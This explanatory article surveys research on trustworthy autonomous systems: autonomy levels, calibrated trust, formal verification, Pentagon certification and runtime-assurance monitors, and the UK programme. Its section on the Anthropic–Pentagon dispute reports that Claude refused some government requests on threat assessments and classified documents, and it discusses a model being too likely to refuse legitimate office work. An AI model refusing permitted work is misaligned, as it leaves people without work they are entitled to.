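# Trustworthiness in research agendas for fully autonomous robots and systems

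## Automation, autonomy and trustworthiness: the terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, with little or no help from a person. Examples include driverless cars, drones, underwater survey vehicles and some software agents. A human supervisor can catch some of a system's mistakes, but without one, the case for using the system has to rest on other grounds. For this reason, governments, research funders and laboratories have made trustworthiness a research goal in its own right since about 2010. They fund work on building systems that deserve to be relied on, and on producing evidence that a particular system does.

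The vocabulary of these research agendas comes from robotics, psychology, software engineering and law, and people often use it loosely.

### Automation and autonomy

An automated robot carries out predefined responses in conditions its designers anticipated. Engineers program a welding robot on an assembly line, for example, to repeat the same movements on the same parts in a space where little else happens. A robot that enters an unknown building to look for survivors is autonomous, because it meets doors, stairs and rubble that nobody could list for it in advance and has to work out its own route.

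Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, make the same distinction. A robot in an assembly plant may run independently, they write, but its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. On their account, autonomy does not require intelligence, since a simple machine can be autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex setting. They also concede that no definition is universally accepted. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, stress the absence of human supervision and control. Under that wording, a welding robot that runs alone overnight comes closer to counting as autonomous.

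The distinction matters for evidence because approval processes, according to Fisher and colleagues, often assume that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the set will stay the same for the system's lifetime. An assembly line roughly fits those assumptions, but an unknown building does not, because nobody can list all its hazards beforehand. If the robot also keeps learning while it works, its own behaviour becomes another unknown.

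### Levels and scope

Fisher and colleagues divide autonomy into seven levels, which roughly follow the six levels of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers.

| Level | What the machine does | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Nothing on its own | Carry out all tasks |
| Low autonomy | Straightforward but non-trivial tasks, entirely alone | Nothing during those tasks; nobody stands ready to take over |
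| Assistance systems | Helps the operator | Keep some control, or be ready to take it back at any time |
| Partial autonomy | Takes full control | Stay engaged, monitor, and be ready to intervene immediately |
| Conditional autonomy | Takes full control during specified tasks | May look away, but must step in on request |
| High autonomy | All planned functions in certain circumstances, such as within a certain area | May leave the system alone |
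| Full autonomy | All its intended tasks | Nothing, at any time |

The paper adds the "low" level to the driving scale, where it fits a little awkwardly because a machine at that level needs no human standby, while one two levels higher needs constant attention. The level counts as low because its tasks are simple. High autonomy, near the top of the scale, applies only under stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain.

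The definition of full autonomy refers to a system's *intended* tasks, which its designers choose. Fisher and colleagues therefore distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much the autonomous part of the system can do. They give the example of two vacuum cleaners. Both cross a room and avoid obstacles, but one also schedules its cleaning around the owner's day, so it has the greater scope. Widening the scope can lower the level of autonomy, because a machine with more tasks is more likely to have one it cannot do alone. Designers often keep the scope narrow to reach a high level. A claim that a product is "fully autonomous" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the product's intended tasks.

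### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system that justify relying on it.

The psychologists' account of trust is slightly narrower. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a system and still not use it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on. (Lee and See use "automation" broadly, for any technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls processes, so their findings cover much of what engineers now call autonomy.)

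People can trust an automated system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew kept relying on it, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit those controllers offered. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, terms they take from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley.

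They propose calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. The idea goes back to Muir in 1987 and Lee and Moray in 1994, but the 2004 review gives it the form relevant here. On a plot of a person's trust against the system's capability, good calibration is the diagonal. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. Trust has poor *resolution* if a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. It lacks *specificity* if it attaches to the machine as a whole and ignores differences between functions, as when a driver who has seen a car keep its lane well assumes that it brakes well too.

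Raising trust is therefore not an achievement in itself. Lee and See report that users accept software more readily when its phrasing suits their personality. Dominant users, for example, like a computer that tells them what they should definitely do. Such phrasing may win users over without changing the quality of the advice.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) surveys the qualities that researchers say make a system trustworthy and sorts them into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, "regulatability" (how easily outsiders can check and understand the system) and ethics. Its definition of a trustworthiness quality is too loose, because it admits any non-functional property that the people concerned see as promoting reliance or adoption. Well-chosen phrasing would qualify. In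 practice, the paper corrects for this by tying trustworthiness to objective assessment against standards, but those standards are uneven. Engineers have fairly mature methods for checking that software functions correctly, while standards for fairness or adaptability still need work. The qualities can also conflict with one another.

### Following one requirement

Verification checks that a machine meets a requirement as stated, such as stopping before it hits a person. The first obstacle is stating the requirement. Leahy and colleagues discuss a similar rule, to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. Following this rule depends on how the system perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it then decides, and how it carries out the decision. Engineers may manage to verify any one of these, but combining the results into a claim about the whole system is much harder.

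For the deciding and moving parts, mathematics can help. Formal verification means proving that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions of its controller. The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The rest allows for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for a whole cycle before the controller's next decision, and so travels further and has to brake from a higher speed. A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A and b both at 1 metre per second squared and a cycle of 0.05 seconds,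 needs 0.61 metres. With brakes twice as strong, it needs 0.33 metres.

People move, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version with a term for the obstacle's top speed. For the same robot and a person who may approach at 1 metre per second, that version gives a distance of about 1.7 metres. It guarantees that the robot will not be moving when contact occurs. Somebody can still walk into it, and it may stop where an approaching person or vehicle has no room to avoid it. A stricter property, which they call passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave the other party room to stop.

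The proof covers every possible run of the model, which no amount of testing can do, but it cannot show that the model is realistic. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the first robot needs to keep about 1.15 metres from a wall. If it still keeps only 0.61 metres, it can hit the wall without contradicting the theorem, because the theorem assumes the original braking power.

Perception is harder to treat this way, because no formula defines what a person looks like to a camera. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) relies on testing instead. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator and recognises pedestrians with a neural network, a program that learns from example images. Its main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, because unnecessary braking can also kill. The team translated this into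 numerical limits, including 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres and 0.1% on false detections per image within 80 metres.

The network alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians in the images the team had set aside for verification, but its false detections, at 0.21%, exceeded the limit. The team then added a second program that rejects images unlike the training data. False detections fell to 0.015%, but misses rose to 3.2%. Both figures now met the requirements.

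The team also ran 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it hit them. SMIRK met its requirement even in the two collisions, because the requirement was only to brake.

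Validation looks for this kind of gap by checking whether the stated requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real need. In the car-safety process that Borg and colleagues followed, verification deals with known dangerous scenarios and validation searches for unknown ones. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic. They don't cover someone who has fallen in the road, so even a perfect verification score would not show how SMIRK responds to that person.

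All this material needs an argument to connect it. Fisher and colleagues describe an assurance case as an organised argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to stated concerns. When the concern is safety, engineers call it a safety case. SMIRK's safety case has 34 documents and other items, including the requirements, the data, the trained model, the test results and a log of known errors. The argument links them to the claim that the pedestrian-recognition component is safe enough within its narrow conditions. Borg and colleagues found that even a system this small needs a large safety case.

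Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the applicable rules. Fisher and colleagues stress that this assessment is legal rather than scientific. SMIRK has no certificate. Its makers wrote the safety case, and academic reviewers read it. The makers warn that nobody should ever put the system in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners readily contributed to the safety argument but were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability.

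### What is left for the person

Human oversight means the ability and duty to watch, correct, stop or answer for what a system does. A person can exercise it by approving each action before the machine takes it, by supervising the machine while it acts by itself, ready to intervene, or only by answering for the system afterwards as its owner, operator or manufacturer.

Approval gives the most control but is often too slow. SMIRK reacts when a collision is less than four seconds away, which leaves a driver little time to consider a request for permission. Supervision is faster but depends on somebody noticing the fault and being able to act on it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice the fault in 24 hours. Borg and colleagues rated the danger of needless braking as barely controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it, and the danger of a missed pedestrian as highly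 controllable, because the driver can still brake. The pedestrian rating assumes an attentive driver, so it no longer holds if the driver is removed, even if the software stays the same.

On the seven-step scale, partial and conditional autonomy still need a person who can intervene. At high and full autonomy the operator may leave, but someone must still answer for the result. That requires records of why the system acted as well as what it did, because physical evidence such as tyre marks may not show the reason. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because its software has judged this the best way to avoid a crash.

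As a system moves toward full autonomy, each step back in a person's role requires its own evidence. Before the person moves from approving to supervising, there must be evidence that they will see trouble in time and can stop it. Moving from supervising to answering afterwards requires evidence about every failure the supervisor used to catch, including those nobody recorded because they were caught.

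## The US military's search for certifiable trust in autonomy, 2010 to 2026

In *Technology Horizons* (2010), a plan for the U.S. Air Force's research up to 2030, chief scientist Werner Dahm identified far greater use of autonomous systems as the main opportunity and the lack of any way to certify them as the main technical barrier. The Pentagon has worked on this problem ever since. In 2026, it is in a legal dispute with a supplier that does not think its own software is reliable enough to choose targets.

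### Why capable machines stayed unused

Dahm began with the cost of staff, the largest of the running costs he hoped to cut. The Air Force had done little research on reducing the number of people it needed. Autonomous machines could take over some of the work and act faster than an adversary who depended on human planning and decisions. He wanted them in almost all Air Force operations, including logistics, mission planning and the defence of computer networks.

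Dahm thought engineers already knew how to build systems with far more autonomy than the Air Force was using, but nobody could verify and validate them. A system that adapts to its surroundings can encounter so many combinations of inputs that testers can try only a negligible fraction. Dahm called these "near-infinite state" systems. Without better evidence, certifiers could approve only fairly low levels of autonomy.

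His answer was research into "certifiable trust in autonomy", by which he mostly meant evidence about the machine rather than people's attitude towards it. He thought the work might take a decade or more. As an interim step, he proposed a demonstration by 2017 in which software would make some or all of the decisions in a mock air operations centre, using recorded or realistic data. Testers would compare its decisions with those of human operators. They would also measure how far people trusted the software and compare that with its performance, a test of calibration in Lee and See's sense.

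Dahm also warned that adversaries might gain an advantage over a US force that held itself to a higher standard by fielding highly autonomous systems without certifying them. That advantage depends on the uncertified systems working, and a machine that nobody has tested properly may fail when an enemy does something new, or attack its own side. Dahm wanted faster progress on certification, but someone else could use the same reasoning to argue for less of it.

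In July 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Pentagon, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The study found that the US military's own autonomy technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the pressing demands of recent wars. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) quotes this finding and the board's recommendation that the Pentagon develop test techniques specific to autonomy. The board also wanted training that explicitly builds operators' trust. Such training could lead operators to trust a system too much unless they also learn where it is weak.

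### How large the testing problem is

Suppose a machine has 100 inputs, each of which can only be yes or no: whether there is an obstacle ahead, for instance, or whether the radio link is working. The number of possible combinations is

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

At a million tests a second, trying every combination of inputs would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, a growth that engineers call state-space explosion.

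Memory has the same effect. A machine with only ten yes/no inputs has 1,024 combinations, which a tester could run through in a moment. But if its decisions depend on its last ten readings of those inputs, there are 1,024¹⁰ possible histories, which is 2¹⁰⁰ again. The working group that wrote the Department of Defense strategy noted that autonomous decisions can depend on what happened earlier, so testers have to consider sequences of situations and not only the current one.

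Although the arithmetic proves that nobody can test every combination of inputs, engineers may still be able to know how the machine will behave. If they can show that a decision to brake depends on only 20 of the 100 inputs, about a million cases remain, and testing them takes one second. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once, as the stopping-distance theorem of Mitsch and colleagues does for every speed and distance in its model. Both approaches need a system whose structure engineers can analyse. A large neural network has much less analysable structure, because almost any input may affect the output.

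Testers can also sample. If a machine's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million passes and no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, however many combinations are possible.

The result depends on drawing test situations in the same proportions as they occur in use, which is difficult in war because an enemy looks for situations in which the machine fails. Even a low failure rate may not be low enough. A machine that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so at three failures per million decisions it would make two or three wrong decisions a day.

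The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more practical estimate of the conditions and scenarios that one system may encounter: billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background traffic, threats and friendly forces. If a realistic simulation of a whole encounter takes a minute, a trillion would need 1.9 million years of computer time, compared with 12 days at a million tests a second. Testers would still have to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

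Dahm's statement that highly autonomous systems were "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" is therefore true if verification means testing every possible situation, but engineers don't test ordinary software exhaustively either. The 2015 working group called it misguided to assume that they do. In practice, engineers build confidence through quality checks, checklists and established procedures. (Elsewhere in the strategy, the group describes current certification as exercising "all possible operational vignettes", which is hard to reconcile with this.) Conventional systems also faced untested situations, but a person was usually there to deal with them.

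### The operator as a safety device

In April 2011 the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven research priorities, a decision that led to the 2015 strategy. The strategy's working group included members from the Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories and from military test centres. The group named four challenges: state-space explosion; unpredictable environments, which include people who react to what the machine does; emergent behaviour, meaning unintended effects of interactions between parts or between systems; and communication between the machine and its operator.

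The group then listed six gaps in how the Pentagon developed and tested systems, and set five research goals. The strategy lists them separately, so the pairing below is approximate.

| Gap | What the Pentagon lacked in 2015 | Closest research goal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Clear, testable statements of what an autonomous system must do | Tools for writing requirements in mathematical form and checking them |
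| Models and standards | Shared models that follow a system from research to final testing | Designs that produce evidence at every step |
| Test capabilities | Ranges, equipment and skills for systems that learn or adapt | Results that accumulate from early simulation to field trials |
| Reliance on the operator | A way to approve systems whose weaknesses an operator can no longer make up for | None specifically |
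| Checks during operation | A way to keep a system within bounds without exhaustive testing beforehand | Monitoring and recovery while the system runs |
| Reuse of evidence | Safety arguments that later projects can use again | Reusable assurance cases |

Two of the gaps concern the human operator. Much existing software is brittle, meaning that it cannot cope with errors or new situations. Certifiers of piloted and remotely controlled vehicles often accepted this because they assumed that the operator would compensate. The working group described the operator as the "ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism", who notices that something is wrong, stops the system and returns it to a safe condition. Stopping may be all the recovery a small ground robot needs, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, so somebody has to fly it home.

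The group argued that this arrangement would break down. As a system's behaviour becomes more complex, the operator finds it harder to understand a decision in time to respond, and where an enemy jams communications, the operator may have only occasional contact with the machine. Better displays and training might help the operator follow the machine's decisions, but they do not help when the link fails. Certifiers would also have to assess the machine and the operator together, as a 2014 study of civil aviation had pointed out, because each now does part of the reasoning.

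As with emergency braking, there may be too little time for a person to review each decision. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of missile defence, where the operator may fail to respond, or may blindly accept or reject the machine's advice. The guidebook recommends testing a system with and without its human operator, including cases where a person is supposed to step in but doesn't. It also recommends testing the moments when control passes between the two.

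None of the five goals of 2015 covered what operators can understand and do, possibly because another Pentagon working group was responsible for human–machine interaction. The problem remained open ten years later, when the guidebook described the Pentagon's models and measures of human–machine teams as neither comprehensive nor mature. It also said that when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

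### A monitor made of software

The working group proposed runtime assurance to perform the checks that operators could no longer make. Engineers divide the system into an untrusted part, which may learn or behave unpredictably, and several simpler parts that they can certify. One of these, a monitor, compares the untrusted part's behaviour with fixed limits. When the system comes too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a transition component, which brings the vehicle into a condition that a basic controller can handle. The basic controller then maintains the critical functions.

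The monitor has to trigger the switch while there is still time to prevent a violation. For example, a drone that must not leave a test range might be flying straight towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. If turning it away takes four seconds, it needs 80 metres, on the cautious assumption that it keeps moving forward at that speed throughout. If the monitor checks its position every half second, the drone may travel another 10 metres before the monitor reacts. The limit therefore has to lie 90 metres inside the boundary.

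With this arrangement, engineers need guarantees only for the monitor, the switch and the backup, rather than for every decision the learned planner makes. The 2025 guidebook recommends the method partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour without losing the vehicle. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has since funded a programme on assurance for systems that learn.

The guidebook also lists the drawbacks of runtime assurance. The monitor uses computing power, and engineers have to verify it too. Most importantly, somebody has to define the boundary of safe behaviour, which is hard when safety depends on many quantities at once. Runtime assurance is much better suited to keeping a weapon inside an area than to stopping it from hitting the wrong thing there. A monitor can easily check a position on a map, but to check whether an object is a legitimate target it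 would have to recognise targets itself, and that recognition would need the same evidence that the untrusted part lacks.

### Licensing a machine in stages

In 2015 the working group imagined a way of certifying autonomous systems that resembles driver licensing. A learner driver does not have to prove in advance that they will handle every road correctly. An examiner watches them perform a sample of tasks, and many licensing systems add permissions as the driver gains experience. Autonomous systems would similarly build up a record of performance, which would serve as precedent much as earlier cases do in law, and "training" would become a method of certification.

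The 2025 guidebook turns the idea into a procedure called task-based certification. Testers break a mission into tasks, write realistic scenarios for each, and measure how accurately, quickly and safely the system performs. A system that does well receives approval for those tasks only, and can earn more approvals as evidence accumulates. For example, a supply truck might begin by driving in daylight on a closed base and get permission for public roads later. The guidebook mentions a vehicle built for marked American roads that the military then needs in Britain or on unmarked roads. Its original approval should not cover either use.

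Testers can judge when a system is ready for the next stage by plotting its failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time and extrapolating the curve. The guidebook warns that most statistical models for this do not account for a change of environment, which the next stage often brings.

Licensing in stages is practical because the military can use a system for simple tasks without first settling whether it is trustworthy in general. It also encourages operators to trust particular functions rather than the whole machine. But the comparison with people has limits. An examiner who sees a person stop for a red car can assume that the person will also stop for a blue one, but would have to test whether a neural network will. Success at separate tasks is also weak evidence that the machine can handle several at once.

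The comparison is weakest for machines that continue to learn after approval. A person who learns to drive at night normally still knows how to park, but a machine that retrains itself can lose earlier skills, so its test results apply only to the version tested. The guidebook notes that new learning may eventually replace nearly all of the original training. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable at first but later make the vehicle useless on brown terrain.

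Machines have one advantage over human candidates, which is that a thousand vehicles running identical copies of a program can all contribute evidence towards a single approval. But the copies also share any fault, so a fault missed in testing affects all thousand vehicles.

### What remained unsolved in 2025

The guidebook shows that much of Dahm's problem remained after 15 years. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test, as they were in 2015. Testers often cannot tell why a machine-learning component produced a particular output, so they do not know what it will do in situations they have not tried, and the number of possible situations has not shrunk.

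The approach has changed more than the problem. Dahm hoped for general methods of certifying highly autonomous systems. The guidebook instead lists 29 methods and practices and advises testers to combine them. In adversarial testing, for instance, testers try to make the system fail, which partly makes up for the weakness of random sampling against an enemy. Other methods include automated searches for the conditions in which performance breaks down, formal verification, and assurance cases.

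Testing also continues after delivery, because the military often uses equipment in ways its designers did not plan. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system may have no crew to work out such techniques or notice when they are failing, so testers have to show that the new use is safe and effective.

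Some of the recommended methods are not yet ready for routine use. The guidebook encourages testers to record a system's internal reasoning during tests, but says that resources for doing this are lacking. It recommends comparing machines with standards for human operators, but the tools are still in development. It refers readers interested in task-based certification to a general 2014 framework for writing information-system requirements. The guidebook is advisory, so programmes may apply its methods unevenly.

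### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon does have binding rules for autonomy in weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and its definition of an autonomous weapon expressly covers systems that fire without such approval. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. In 2010 Dahm had expected humans to keep control over strike decisions for the foreseeable future, but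 the directive set out how officials could approve a weapon that works without that control.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the proposal with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment review it again with the vice chairman.

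The reviewers must see evidence of rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, including an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. Developers must show that software changes made after the initial operational tests have not weakened critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, can require further tests when a change gives the weapon a new operating state. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

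The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. The guidebook defends policies without fixed numbers, arguing that such numbers quickly become outdated and encourage developers to aim at the number instead of the purpose behind it. It notes that the 2012 directive needed only minor changes in 2023, despite the progress in AI. The drawback is that the amount of evidence required depends heavily on the judgement of the officials who review it. As of September 2025, the guidebook treated the 2023 version as current policy.

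Other countries may apply different standards, as Dahm feared. The guidebook reports that 58 states, including the United States, have endorsed a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration.

### The dispute with Anthropic

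According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, wanted to keep its restrictions on using them for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans during negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration. Anthropic sued in March 2026.

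Anthropic and the government both appealed to reliability but meant different things by it. Anthropic argues that today's AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The government worried that Claude might be unavailable when the military needed it. The Justice Department argued in a court filing that the restrictions created uncertainty about how the Pentagon could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Claude had also refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's account of the appeal record, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

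Both concerns could be valid, because a model could be too error-prone to choose targets and also too likely to refuse legitimate office work. The Pentagon's guidebook lists both safety and availability among the qualities of a trustworthy system. The reported government arguments do not rebut Anthropic's claim about targeting errors, which leaves open the worry about refusals in other tasks.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagree about who should decide. The Pentagon says private companies should not be able to constrain military action. It has a chain of command that answers for the use of force, and a review process that would still apply to an autonomous weapon containing Claude, whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic's restriction also gives the developer a veto. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and a contractual limit remains in force even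 if officials are willing to accept weak evidence. But a company does not answer to the public for military decisions, and its limits may prevent uses the law permits.

Courts have reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March, remarking that if the Pentagon had genuine security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against a critic. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That case concerned a separate exclusion under a broader procurement law. PJ Media reports that the majority accepted that uncertainty about Claude's performance was a security risk, even without malicious intent by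 Anthropic, and that Lin's August ruling appeared to remain in effect.

The courts based these rulings on procurement law and free speech, so they did not settle whether a model like Claude can select targets reliably. If the Pentagon proposed a weapon that used one this way, its reviewers under Directive 3000.09 would have to decide how many errors are acceptable and whether the available tests can detect them.

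## The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

The Pentagon's researchers mainly wanted to know whether an autonomous machine would do its job and stay within its limits. A delivery robot can do both and still film people through their windows, or damage a parked car and leave the owner with nobody to complain to. By 2019, advisers to the European Commission held that such failures made a system less trustworthy. In 2020, the UK set up a national research programme with a similarly broad goal.

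### Seven requirements from Brussels

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after an earlier draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Under the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements.

| Requirement | What the group asked for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and oversee the system |
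| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, and has a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and control access to it |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with an AI system and get explanations they can follow |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, and disabled people can use it |
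| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits future generations and does not neglect other living beings |
| Accountability | Somebody answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress |

Almost everything that Dahm meant by "certifiable trust" falls under technical robustness and safety. The other requirements need different kinds of evidence. For example, trials can measure how often a vehicle brakes too late, but not whether anyone will compensate the people it hits. That depends on courts, insurers and the operating company, so a certifier could not determine it by examining only the vehicle.

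The oversight requirement is compatible with a high degree of autonomy. The group accepted three arrangements: a human in the loop, who can intervene in each decision; a human on the loop, who monitors the system as it works; and a human in command, who decides whether and when to use it. Full autonomy removes the need for a human in the loop, but an owner who can take a driverless bus out of service is still in command of it, even if nobody monitors its driving.

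The group also wrote a checklist to help developers apply the requirements. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019, and the final version appeared in July 2020. Developers fill it in themselves, which may help them notice a problem they had overlooked. But no independent body assesses their answers, so a completed checklist is much weaker evidence than a certificate.

### The programme and its two aims

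In Britain, the concern was partly about public opinion. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a project page from the Horizon research institute at the University of Nottingham, gives genetically modified crops and fracking as examples of how strongly public opinion can affect an industry. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, wanted to avoid something similar with autonomous machines. According to Research Professional News, UKRI announced a programme aimed at "tearing down barriers that can prevent society from trusting and using" them.

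The programme had £33 million from a government fund for research priorities. In June 2020, £12 million of this went to a hub led by the University of Southampton, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists BAE Systems, the BBC, Shell and Unilever among more than 60 organisations that joined the hub. The hub's director was Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton.

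The hub was to coordinate separate research projects called nodes. Seven were planned, but UKRI funded six. The node on trust brought roboticists together with psychologists and cognitive scientists. It cost £3 million, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*.

In September 2021, researchers from across the programme held a workshop on how to specify what a trustworthy system must do. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) lists ten open problems based on the discussion, six of which correspond to the programme's nodes.

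| Node | Leader and university at launch | Problem raised at the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu, York | Describing human behaviour well enough for a machine to cooperate with people |
| Trust | Helen Hastie, Heriot-Watt | Describing how a robot should adapt to a person whose needs change |
| Functionality | Shane Windsor, Bristol | Setting standards for machines whose functions change during use |
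| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi, Leicester | Designing systems that are easy to check |
| Security | Neeraj Suri, Lancaster | Specifying security as the public understands it |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy, Edinburgh | Establishing what a rule is really meant to achieve |

The hub's stated aim was to help develop systems that are "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice" by both the public and the government. Engineers can work on trustworthiness by examining machines, but trust is about people's attitudes, so researchers have to ask people or watch what they do. The programme could achieve one without the other, since people sometimes trust faulty machines and reject good ones.

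Much of the publicity was about building trust. Nadhim Zahawi, then business minister, called the programme essential for increasing people's confidence, and King's College London's *Building trust in Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the £33 million as an investment in building trust. The funder's head of AI and robotics, Anna Angus-Smyth, put trustworthiness first but gave wider adoption as the reason for improving it. Adoption is a poor measure of trustworthiness because it can also rise when systems are advertised or people have no alternative.

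UKRI was more careful in 2021, when it offered up to £3 million for further projects on responsibility. Its call for proposals required systems to be "demonstrably trustworthy" and subject to meaningful oversight. UKRI also sought research on how to trace responsibility for a system's decisions and failures, a topic the European group had listed under accountability.

The two aims also meant that the programme had to convince the public, which is harder than convincing the certifiers Dahm needed to persuade. Certifiers can read a technical report and ask for more tests. Most members of the public will never see the tests, so they have to judge the machine by how it behaves near them and by what they think of the people responsible for it.

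### Specifying before verifying

A specification is a definitive description of a system that developers can build to and check against. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that every verification method needs one. A tester uses it to decide which results count as failures, a runtime monitor uses it to detect when to step in, and a mathematician needs a statement to prove.

One example is a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Some software can automatically construct a robot's controller from such a requirement by searching for one that works in every situation the specification allows. In this case, the software reported that no such controller existed. The specification did not include the assumption that walls stay still, so the software allowed for walls that move and strike the robot. Once engineers added that assumption, the problem disappeared.

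A human warehouse worker would never need to be told that assumption, but engineers have to find such gaps one at a time. Each assumption they add limits the guarantee, as the assumed braking power does in the stopping-distance proof.

Incomplete specifications can also cause false alarms. Verifiers of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, got a warning about a nonexistent fault. They had to make the specification much more complex to remove the warning. That was probably the right choice, but a complex specification is harder for a doctor or regulator to read and challenge.

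Some demands are difficult to specify. Radiologists can often recognise a disease in a scan without being able to list everything they look for, so developers may settle for software that agrees with the experts' answers. Such software can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite software that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy by using irrelevant features of the images. It would have met a specification that required only agreement with the experts.

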